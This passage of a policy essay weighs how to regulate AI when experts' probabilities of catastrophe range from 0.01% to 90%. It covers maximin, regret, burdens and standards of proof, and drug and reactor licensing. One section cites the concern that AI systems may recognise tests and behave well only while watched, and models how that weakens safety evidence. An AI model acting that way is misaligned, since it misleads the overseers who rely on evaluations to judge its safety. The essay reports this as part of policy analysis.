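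Gardiner wanted to give a firmer basis to the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises as "better safe than sorry". Regulators once ignored possible harms for lack of scientific proof. By the time they had proof that asbestos caused lung disease, for example, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak version of the principle, in which a lack of certainty is no reason to avoid precautions, from a strong version, in which it is a reason to take them.

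Gardiner would apply maximin only under three conditions, which he took from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the person choosing cares little about what they give up by playing safe. Everyone in the AI debate accepts that catastrophe would be unacceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about forecasts supports the first condition, so their argument could help justify the kind of precaution they oppose.

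This leaves the question of how much people would give up by taking precautions. Tegmark's promise of a golden age of useful AI implies that they would give up little, because only superintelligence would have to wait. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that if a precaution requires almost no sacrifice, nobody needs a special principle to see that they should take it.

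He would keep maximin for some harder cases, and he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it. For example, a new technology might at best produce $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which seems silly because $10 million is a small loss for a country. Maximin looks much more sensible if the worst case is mass death and the best case is slightly cheaper software. AI is a difficult case because it could cause mass death but could also help cure major diseases.

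Sunstein imagines a society that follows maximin everywhere and faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. It would have to spend heavily on the catastrophes first, and might have no money left for the other dangers, even the very likely ones. Gardiner answers that only realistic threats should count. This helps, and it explains why governments don't prepare for alien invasions, but Sunstein notes that calling a threat unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability. People who use maximin for AI therefore still have to agree that catastrophe is a realistic possibility, though they can do that without agreeing on a number.

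Economists often object that maximin would make sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection when probabilities are completely unknown, because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with. He accepts a version of it when people know that the probability is in a narrow, low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Someone who is confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe is that low has little reason to use maximin.

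### Precaution against the precaution

Regulation can also do harm, which a cautious person has to consider. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, is "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Strict regulation of genetically modified food, for instance, might prevent an unknown harm but deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

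Paralysis is a serious problem for the precautionary principle as a universal rule, but less so for a narrow rule about catastrophes. Sunstein himself says in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as countries do against terrorism. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends precautions against worst cases partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much is at stake in a catastrophic loss, and because politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. By 2024 he thought strong protective measures were reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more.

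The narrow version can favour regulation because the usual harms of regulating AI, such as slower growth and delayed treatments, are much less bad than extinction. But if regulation could itself lead to extinction, the worst case is the same with or without the rule, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who thinks that restrictions would hand superintelligence to a reckless government will see the choice this way, so people who accept maximin can still disagree about what a rule would do.

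People can be cautious without using maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who assume unfavourable probabilities when they have no precise ones from people who give more weight to bad outcomes, an approach Buchak has developed. Someone might choose between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1 to them, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Music school has the slightly higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99. A cautious person might weight success by the square of its probability, which makes law school worth about 0.98 and music school 0.1.

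Applied to AI, squaring has a modest effect. Someone who puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 99.99% would weight the good outcome at about 99.98% and the catastrophe at about 0.02%, as if it were twice as likely. This halves the break-even probability. To support the $10 trillion rule at 0.01%, they would have to use roughly the 300th power instead of the square. Such a person would also choose law school over a 98% chance of succeeding in music, which Buchak considers unreasonably cautious. Reasonable differences in caution therefore can't offset the gap between estimates of 0.01% and 90%.

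Buchak also points out that people who agree about every probability and every value can still reasonably differ in how much risk they accept, especially in a one-time gamble that could end very badly. AI catastrophe is such a gamble, so people who agreed on p(doom) could still disagree about rules. For policies that affect others, she would settle this by presuming that people whose attitudes to risk are unknown are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be.

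### Rules that hold up across beliefs

Another approach, robust decision making, starts from the policies. Analysts work out how each candidate policy would do in many plausible futures, look for one that does acceptably in most of them, and study the futures in which it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor want something similar, and they add that a policy should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This requirement is demanding because the policy's other benefits must outweigh its harms, without counting any catastrophes it might prevent. A reader of their essay replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

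The main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the futures and decide what counts as doing well. One common method is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. With estimates from 0.01% to 90%, adopting the $10 trillion rule wastes nearly $10 trillion if the lowest estimate is right, while rejecting it gives up a net benefit of about $296 trillion if the highest is right. The larger regret comes from rejecting the rule, so the analyst adopts it. The analyst would do the same whenever the highest estimate on the list exceeded about 6%, so in effect the person with the highest estimate decides. An analyst could instead look for a policy that does well in most futures, but would then have to decide how many futures of each kind to include, which is similar to assigning probabilities.

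Defenders can reply that the method's purpose is to find a policy's weak points so that people can plan for them. A government might adopt a cheap rule now and agree in advance what evidence would make it adopt a more expensive one. This seems sensible if the evidence is likely to come in time. In 2003, the US government told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but also warned that delay has costs. Sunstein, who cites this guidance, points out that the same lack of data usually prevents an agency from calculating those costs.

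Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a stricter test in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. They introduce it with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow was filled with natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that the filling was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they could learn the answer only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each man expected to gain $35, so both wanted to bet. But whoever won, together they would lose $50. An outsider can tell that the bet is wasteful without knowing what is in the pillow.

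Under their "belief-neutral" criterion, a planner calls a choice efficient or inefficient only if that verdict holds under every reasonable belief. The reasonable beliefs are those of the people involved and every weighted average of them. A safety rule's expected net benefit, p × r × L − C, is linear in p, so a rule that is worthwhile at both the lowest and highest estimates is worthwhile at every estimate in between. If everyone agrees that the $10 billion rule removes a tenth of the risk, it meets the criterion for the whole range from 0.01% to 90%, and the planner can adopt it without deciding whose estimate is right.

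The planner cannot reach a verdict on the two more expensive rules. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that such cases will arise. In their example, Wilson is 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. The bet is now beneficial if Wilson is right and wasteful if Stiglitz is right, so it is neither efficient nor inefficient under their criterion. Costly rules against AI catastrophe are much more like this case than the one with an ordinary pillow.

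Agreement about the overall risk can sometimes help a planner justify a rule. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe drivers who all know the average accident rate but each believe that accidents happen to other people. None of them wears a seat belt, but a planner can use the agreed average to justify requiring it. There is no agreed average for AI catastrophe. Their criterion also assumes that some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and they set aside disagreements that come from different starting assumptions. The follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that many disagreements about AI are of this kind. Later work such as *Robust Social Planning* (2025) fits the AI case better because it studies a planner who worries that people's beliefs may be distorted but does not assume that they are.

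### The same rule for different reasons

People can support the same rule for different benefits. If a rule also brings benefits worth B that are unrelated to catastrophe, its break-even probability falls to (C − B) / (r × L). A cybersecurity rule that costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion of ordinary theft is worth having even for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at zero. A rule with such benefits can also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that it help even if the risk is negligible.

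In his work on constitutional law, Sunstein calls such a bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a practical conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose using these agreements in AI policy when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They say such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They were writing about the split between people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers, but the idea applies equally well to people with different p(doom)s. One person might support limits on publishing easily misused research because they worry about criminals, and another because they worry about what much more advanced systems could do. Ball and Tegmark's shared support for screening orders for synthetic genetic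 material is probably an agreement of this sort.

These agreements can break down. Stix and Maas warn that people who have never examined their disagreement may not know when it will resurface. If gene synthesis screening became very expensive, for example, someone who values it mainly for preventing ordinary accidents might drop it long before someone who fears extinction. An early agreement may also cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. Stix and Maas accept that such agreements are stopgaps. They also accept that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute, and someone with a very low p(doom) may well be among them.

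Another danger is that people support a rule because they expect different results from it. Suppose a law requires expensive safety tests. One person supports it because they are sure the tests will show that AI is harmless and end calls for restrictions. Another is sure the tests will show that AI is dangerous and lead to a ban. Brunnermeier and colleagues call unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs spurious. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, among others, had pointed out the problem earlier. The tests are as wasteful as cutting open the pillow if both people would ignore an unwelcome result, but they could be well worth the money if both would accept it, because it would then affect what they do next.

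Stix and Maas also worry about agreement on principles too vague to guide anyone, so they want these agreements to concern concrete policies. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" is easy to sign and requires nothing in particular, whereas a certification scheme with named tests specifies what a company has to do. Ball and Tegmark's shared acceptance of a burden of proof doesn't meet this standard, because they would place the burden on opposite sides.

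## What a burden of proof settles and what it leaves open

The phrase "burden of proof" covers several rules, so two people can agree about one without noticing that they disagree about another. A law that requires developers to demonstrate safety must specify who has to produce evidence, who loses if the evidence is inadequate, how strong the evidence must be, and what the developer may do in the meantime.

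### Four rules under one name

American courts long used "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. Whoever carries the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The difference mattered in the US Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The judge who heard his claim found each side's evidence equally convincing and decided for him, because the Department of Labor resolved ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court struck down this practice because a 1946 statute puts the burden of persuasion on the person asking for the benefit, so a tie on the same medical evidence now counted against Ondecko.

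The standard of proof is a separate matter. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court explained that a standard sets how confident the decision-maker must be, and so divides the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute over money, the claimant only has to be more likely right than wrong, so the sides share the risk roughly equally. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts almost all the risk of a mistake on society. Frank Addington's mother wanted a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely, and he argued that Texas should have to meet the prosecutor's standard. The Court chose an intermediate one, "clear and convincing" evidence. It doubted whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, given how uncertain psychiatric diagnosis is. Predictions about how a new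 AI model will behave are probably no more certain.

A rule about release also leaves open what a developer may do with a model before release. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, describes the dangers of this period in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). People inside a company could misuse a powerful model, the model could behave in ways the company didn't intend, and thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The interim rule also determines who suffers if the regulator is slow. A developer that must wait for approval loses money, but if the system may run until the regulator objects, the public carries the risk.

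People in the AI debate often argue about one of these rules when they mean another. In the post *Reframing the burden of proof* (also published as *Shifting the burden of proof*), Akash (2023) objected to the assumption, made by some people who test AI models, that a model is safe if testers find nothing wrong with it. Akash wanted companies to show that their models are safe, and hoped that researchers would work out what evidence could establish this "beyond a reasonable doubt".

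On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, one reader agreed with Akash but preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", because "proof" suggested something conclusive. In practice, the reader expected a company to report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model and to say it had found no problems. Another reader thought Akash's standard, on its most obvious reading, would ban AI development.

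Both readers were complaining about the standard, which renaming the burden doesn't lower. The new name could also do harm, because legal writers once proposed "burden of evidence" as a name for the burden of production alone, as the US Supreme Court recounts. On that meaning, a company would meet its burden by handing over its report, and the rule wouldn't determine who loses if the report is unconvincing. Akash clearly wanted the company to lose in that case. It would be better to keep the burden of persuasion on the company and set a standard it has some chance of meeting.

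### One untested system

Suppose a developer finishes a model and there is no evidence about whether it can help people make biological weapons, because nobody has tested it. If the developer carries the burden of persuasion, the model stays off the market, and if the regulator carries it, the model goes on sale. The outcome is the same whether officials privately put the risk at 0.01% or 90%, as long as they follow the rule. In this sense, a burden of proof can replace an agreed probability.

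It also matters who has to produce the evidence (the burden of production). If the regulator has to run the tests but the developer can't go ahead without them, the regulator can block a model by never testing it. If the developer has to run the tests but the regulator has to make the case against the model, the developer can run a few weak tests, report that they found nothing, and go ahead.

Anthropic faced a similar situation when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company's tests did not find definitive evidence that the model had reached the capability thresholds for stricter safeguards, which are based on capabilities relevant to biological and other weapons. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that further testing would find such evidence, so it applied the stricter safeguards. With the opposite default, the same test results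 would have led to a release without them. Anthropic's default was practical because it required adding safeguards rather than withholding the model.

Legislators can also split the burdens. A bill drafted by Anthropic would make developers test their models and publish the findings (The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*), but the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge to halt a release (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*). Developers would carry the burden of production and the government, apparently, the burden of persuasion. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared frontier models to airplanes and said that the government should block models that fall short of high safety standards (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The comparison suggests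 that developers should have to satisfy the government, which is stricter than what the bill seems to require.

### The argument for putting the burden on developers

Developers choose to create the risk, so it seems fair to make them justify it to the people they expose. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues add in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that high-risk industries with mature safety practices already work this way. The best objection is that a developer is rarely the only cause of the harm. A terrorist might misuse the model, and a rival might have released a similar one anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that accounts for what other public models can already do. A developer whose model adds little to those capabilities can argue that it creates little risk. This argument is reasonable for one model, but if every developer uses it, each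 small increase in risk is accepted and the total keeps growing.

Developers also know the most about their systems. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them. But she sees this as a reason for distrust, because outsiders will struggle to check what the companies tell them. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to give them the burden of production, but not much of a reason to give them the burden of persuasion, because a government can order a company to hand over everything it knows and still decide in the company's favour when the evidence is evenly balanced.

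A company that spends billions on a model can also afford to have it tested, whereas outside auditors usually have far less money and less access. Small companies and universities might not be able to afford the same tests, so an expensive requirement could protect the largest developers from competition. A rich company still can't run a test that nobody has invented, and Karnofsky (*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, 2024) thinks that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, even with heavy investment in research.

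The last premise is that a wrong approval may be irreversible, while a wrong delay usually isn't. A developer whose safe model is wrongly refused can come back with better evidence, but nobody can correct the approval of a model that kills everyone. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards.

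But delay permanently harms anyone who dies waiting. Suppose an AI system would save 100,000 American lives a year and a regulator holds it back for five years. The delay causes 500,000 deaths. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans and that the delay removes the risk completely. The delay then prevents more deaths than it causes only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.15%. Someone who puts the probability at 0.01% would expect the delay to prevent 34,000 deaths and cause 500,000. Counting future generations would lower the 0.15% threshold a lot, but people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of the new threshold will still disagree about which mistake is worse.

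Ball describes other drawbacks of delay in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay that he marked as not representing OpenAI's views. He thinks developers can learn which safeguards work only from large-scale public use, so withholding a model also delays safety research. He also fears that restricted access would leave the most powerful technology with a few already powerful groups, including the federal government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national or international effort to build very advanced AI, accepts the drawbacks of delay. It would require technical teams to demonstrate safety to a board at set stages. It concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary because the teams may be unable to make a watertight case that a very advanced model is safe before training it.

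The first three premises make a good case for requiring developers to produce evidence. The case for ruling against them when the evidence is inadequate depends mainly on irreversibility, and so partly on how likely catastrophe is. A legislature can adopt this rule without an agreed probability, but it can't expect people with very low estimates to accept the argument for it.

### Three assessors and one set of tests

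Suppose the legislature adopts the rule anyway, so a regulator may approve a system only if the probability that its release causes a catastrophe is below one in a million. The developer submits test results with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of safety, which means a safe system would be 1,000 times more likely than a dangerous one to produce them.

To combine this evidence with a prior, an assessor turns the prior into odds by dividing the probability of catastrophe by the probability of no catastrophe. The assessor then divides the odds by 1,000 and turns the result back into a probability.

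| Prior | Odds before the tests | Odds after the tests | Probability after the tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | About 1 in 10 million | Approve |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | About 1 in 100,000 | Refuse |
| 90% | 9 | 0.009 | About 0.9% | Refuse |

The assessors agree about the burden, the threshold and the strength of the tests, and none of them has made a mistake. They still reach different decisions because they started with different priors. With these tests, assessors whose prior is below about 0.1% will approve the system and the rest will refuse.

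The rule moves the disagreement from whether to regulate to how to judge the evidence. Without any tests, all three assessors would refuse, because even the lowest estimate, 0.01%, is a hundred times the threshold. So they agree that the developer must supply evidence, and disagree only once it has. The most optimistic assessor needs a likelihood ratio of just over 100, while the most pessimistic needs about 9 million.

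These priors are also more extreme than they would be for most systems. Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% covered AI's whole future, while an assessor has to estimate the danger from one system. Tegmark would presumably put the risk from a program that reads X-rays close to zero. The problem is worst for the most advanced systems, where people have the least experience to base a prior on.

Assessors may also disagree about the tests, and a small doubt about them can matter as much as a large difference in priors. Wasil and colleagues warn that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Suppose the most optimistic assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a dangerous system would recognise these tests and behave well. A dangerous system would then pass slightly more than 1% of the time, so even if a safe system always passes, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about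 91. The assessor ends up at 1.1 in a million and narrowly refuses.

Strong enough evidence would bring all the assessors into agreement, but it may be very hard to get. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small piece of an argument that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks. The piece had seven parts, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. By the same arithmetic, reducing the doubt about the whole to one in a million would require reducing it to one in seven million for each part. A flaw in the argument wouldn't necessarily make the system dangerous, and independent arguments for the same claim might help. But few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a judgment about a new technology.

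### Containing the disagreement

A regulator can reduce the influence of individual priors by setting the pass criteria in advance. If the law lists the tests and the pass marks, an assessor only has to check the results, and the assessors in the table would have to reach the same decision. Without such criteria, a burden of proof can become an indefinite refusal. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* that the administration was in effect requiring prior approval for frontier models, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what would earn it. He therefore expected every request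 for a general release to be refused until there was some kind of standard.

However, somebody has to set the pass marks, and a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% will want much higher ones than a person who puts it at 0.01%. Developers may also learn to pass the tests without making their systems safer, and the tests go out of date. Ball thought that a standard written that June might be irrelevant by September. AI companies have not solved the problem either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that Google DeepMind specifies no confidence level or safety margin for accepting a risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the question of how developers could apply acceptance criteria more consistently. Karnofsky would rather have companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them than wait decades for good criteria.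 He admits that the early commitments will often lack much justification. Each revision also lets people reopen the dispute about the risk.

Another method is to assess specific paths to harm instead of catastrophe in general. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators set a separate probability limit for each kind of harm, for example 1 in 100,000 for both AI-enabled biological weapons and widespread loss of control. This helps because people can examine a path step by step, as Ball did when a new model changed his mind about pandemics. But a system can pass every assessment and still cause harm in a way that nobody listed.

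Small limits also add up. Four of the eight categories in their illustrative table have a limit of 1 in 100,000. If a hundred systems each reached the limit in all four, the chance of at least one of these harms would be about 0.4%, or 40 times Ball's figure for catastrophe. They don't specify whether the limits apply to a system, a company or a year, which could change the total greatly.

A panel with a voting rule always produces a decision, but the decision may depend on who appoints the members. Suppose five assessors have priors of 0.01%, 0.05%, 1%, 10% and 90%, and they all accept the likelihood ratio of 1,000. Two approve the system and three refuse, so a majority vote blocks it. If a new government replaces the member at 1% with another at 0.05%, the same system passes on the same evidence. A unanimity rule would give a veto to the member at 90%, who might never approve a frontier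 model.

Discussion could help the members understand each other's reasons. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose job is to find flaws in the developer's argument. They also tried a version of the Delphi method in which AI models replace the experts, so that others can reproduce the estimates. This makes it easier to see where a number came from, but a reproducible number can still be wrong. A legislature might also hesitate to let AI models judge the safety of AI.

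Assessors could also follow conservative conventions, such as treating any dangerous capability as present unless the developer has ruled it out. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4. A law could require every assessor to start from the same prior. If that prior were 1%, a developer would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, and the tests in the example would be insufficient whoever assessed them.

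An official prior ends the disagreement among assessors only because the legislature has chosen a number that many people think is wrong. Conservative assumptions can also compound. If an assessor multiplies six estimates that are each ten times too high, the result is a million times too high. Safeguards based on such estimates may make a useful product much less useful. Ball thought the safeguards on Fable were extremely restrictive in some respects, although he accepted that caution was probably wise for a public release.

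### What advocates and developers each have to show

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is different from the claim that a particular system is safe. Requiring developers to disprove the first claim before anyone has made a case for it would assume the very danger that is supposed to justify the requirement. If governments had treated every past technology this way, they would probably have blocked many useful ones. But once there is a good case that a kind of system could be catastrophic, it seems reasonable to ask whoever builds one to show that theirs is safe. Governments could ask the builders of nuclear power plants for evidence of safety, for example, without waiting for a reactor accident.

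So advocates of regulation could carry the general burden of proof and developers the specific one. That would partly satisfy both Ball, who would put the burden on advocates, and Tegmark, who would put it on developers. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball calls the basic concerns about the security and safety of frontier AI serious and legitimate, so he seems to accept the general claim for at least some catastrophic risks. But he also wants advocates to show that a regulatory system would be worth the burdens it imposes, which takes more than showing that the danger is real.

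People could still disagree about the standard of proof for the general claim. If advocates only have to show that catastrophe is a realistic possibility, they can point to the surveys of AI researchers and to known dangerous capabilities, and nobody has to agree on a number. If they have to show that the probability is above, say, 1%, regulation has to wait for the agreement on probability that the burden of proof was supposed to make unnecessary. The lower standard is easier to defend when meeting it leads to required tests than when it leads to a 20-year delay.

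The Statement on Superintelligence divides the burdens differently, because it calls for scientific consensus on the safety of superintelligence in general. No single company can easily establish that, and a company that paid for the research would also be helping its rivals. Tegmark's licensing plan is more workable because each company would have to make a case only for its own system. But if nobody knows how to control any superintelligence, the first company to apply would still have to solve the general problem.

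## How medicines, reactors, aircraft and chemicals are approved

Tegmark argues that governments should license AI because they already license other dangerous technologies. In the debate he mentioned medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before they sell or build anything. Legislators mostly imposed those rules before people agreed on the probability of disaster, so they could presumably do the same for AI. But the rules vary more than Tegmark suggested, and he got some of the facts wrong.

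### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could sell a drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for bacterial infections, in a chemical similar to antifreeze, and sold it as a cherry-flavoured elixir. It killed 107 people, many of them children. As Bren (2001) recounts, the government fined the company $26,100 but could punish it only for misbranding, because an elixir is supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

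Congress then passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Companies now had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the agency intervened. In 1962 Congress removed this default, so companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, companies also had to show that their drugs worked, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts.

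Congress passed the 1938 drug law in response to a disaster, and the 1962 law in response to one that, according to the FDA, the country had narrowly averted. Neither law depended on an estimate of how often drugs would cause disasters.

A company now needs the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and must then run three phases of trials with growing numbers of participants (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Phase I typically checks for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, while Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA can let trials begin with very little evidence because the number of people at risk grows only as the evidence does. This method relies on harm staying within the trial, as it does when a drug poisons 20 volunteers. An AI system that escapes human control might harm people outside the trial.

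### Thalidomide

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a sedative that also relieved morning sickness. He says in The Cognitive Revolution's transcript that American women took it and that more than 100,000 American babies were born without arms or legs. But the FDA did not approve thalidomide for any use until decades later, and identified 17 American children with birth defects linked to the drug. Bren gives an estimate of more than 10,000 affected children in 46 countries. Tegmark may have been thinking of another worldwide figure. The Thalidomide Trust's *About Thalidomide* reports a widespread belief that the drug affected as many as 100,000 babies, including those who died before birth.

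The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because the United States escaped the worst of the disaster by requiring evidence in advance. The manufacturer applied for approval in September 1960, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier. She found that the toxicity studies were too short and the data on how the body absorbs the drug were inadequate. The reports from doctors read more like testimonials than scientific studies. Each time she told the company its application was incomplete, it had to resubmit, and the 60-day review period started again. The company complained to her superiors and told her it wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, the best season for sleeping pills.

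That December, a British doctor reported nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Kelsey began to suspect that the drug could also harm a fetus and asked for more data. In November 1961, 14 months after the application, a German paediatrician identified thalidomide as the cause of a wave of severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application the following March.

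Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence was inadequate, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. She hadn't shown that the drug caused birth defects, and at first she had no particular reason to suspect that it did. Nobody had to estimate the probability of birth defects either. If she had needed to prove that the drug was dangerous, she would have had little evidence until the German findings, and by then many American women might have taken it.

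Kelsey blocked thalidomide for more than a year without proving it unsafe, which fits the FDA's account better than the claim in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* that she needed such proof to reject it. But the 60-day default did work against her. The company carried the burden of proof only as long as a reviewer kept objecting, and a less stubborn reviewer might have stopped. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Helen Taussig, an American paediatric cardiologist who investigated the disaster, was convinced that the US system would have let thalidomide through. The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that the law had worked. They may both be right, because the law gave Kelsey the power to refuse but did not ensure that she would use it.

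The law also failed to control what happened before approval. The company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors on what it called an investigational basis, and the doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and Tantibanchachai attributes the 17 American cases to this group. Some of the doctors kept no record of who had received the drug. The American children were harmed by a careless version of what Tegmark suggested in the debate, which was to give such a drug to a small number of mothers first. The 1962 amendments therefore made companies submit plans for their trials and obtain patients' consent. A rule that covered only the public release of AI models would similarly fail to control what happens before release.

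### The cost of delay

The FDA was right to refuse thalidomide, but a fair assessment of the agency also has to count the useful drugs it delayed or that companies never developed. Tantibanchachai reports that the agency approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the amendments for this fall and for higher prices, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause, because other things may have changed at the same time.

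The removal of worthless drugs probably explains only part of the fall. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found that about a third of them didn't work. If a third of the earlier 46 drugs a year were useless, that still leaves about 31 useful ones, roughly twice the later number.

In 1965 a doctor in Israel found that thalidomide helped patients with a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998, with a patient registry and regular pregnancy tests. A drug that is unacceptable as a sleeping pill can be valuable under strict controls, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be too general.

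Ball accepts that companies should test drugs before people take them, but he objects that the FDA's methods lock in an outdated view of disease. The agency assumes that a disease is much the same in everyone who has it, so it asks for average results from large groups of patients. Ball argues that cancer and Alzheimer's disease vary so much between patients that people need personalised treatments, which the present system cannot handle. Companies and researchers who make a living from large trials have an interest in keeping them.

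Recent events partly support him. According to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), doctors had to design a gene-editing treatment specifically for a baby known as KJ, who was waiting for a liver transplant, and the FDA cleared their plan after a week of review. In February 2026 the agency published draft guidance for similar therapies that have too few patients for an ordinary trial. Instead of running one, a company could show that it has identified the abnormality behind the disease, that its therapy corrects the abnormality, and that treated patients do better than untreated patients usually do. Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, said this was the agency's first such framework "after 25 years". Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, reports a further plan in October for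 therapies that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease.

A 25-year delay harms patients who die waiting, and the February draft focuses on rare genetic conditions rather than Ball's examples of cancer and Alzheimer's. But Mondaq's *FDA Proposes New Evidence Playbook For Individualized Therapies* points out that the draft creates no new approval pathway and that companies must still meet the existing legal standards. The FDA was able to change the kind of evidence it accepts without asking Congress to change the burden of proof. An AI law could allow similar changes by leaving the details of the tests to guidance, which is easier to revise than a statute.

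### Nuclear reactors

The US government licensed nuclear reactors before anyone could calculate how likely they were to melt down. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company had to satisfy the Atomic Energy Commission that its plant would adequately protect the public. In 1957, WASH-740, a study for the commission, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. Some of the experts consulted refused to give a probability because they thought it would be meaningless. Others gave figures between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each large reactor.

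The highest of these estimates was 10,000 times the lowest, a slightly larger ratio than that between Tegmark's estimate and Ball's. The government went ahead with licensing anyway. But all the experts agreed that a major accident was very unlikely, so their disagreement mattered less than one ranging from 0.01% to 90%.

The commission relied on engineering rules. Designers had to assume certain accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and show that the plant could withstand them even if a safety component also failed. For example, a 1974 rule required the metal around the fuel to stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in such an accident. Two engineers could agree that a design met this rule while disagreeing about how often pipes break.

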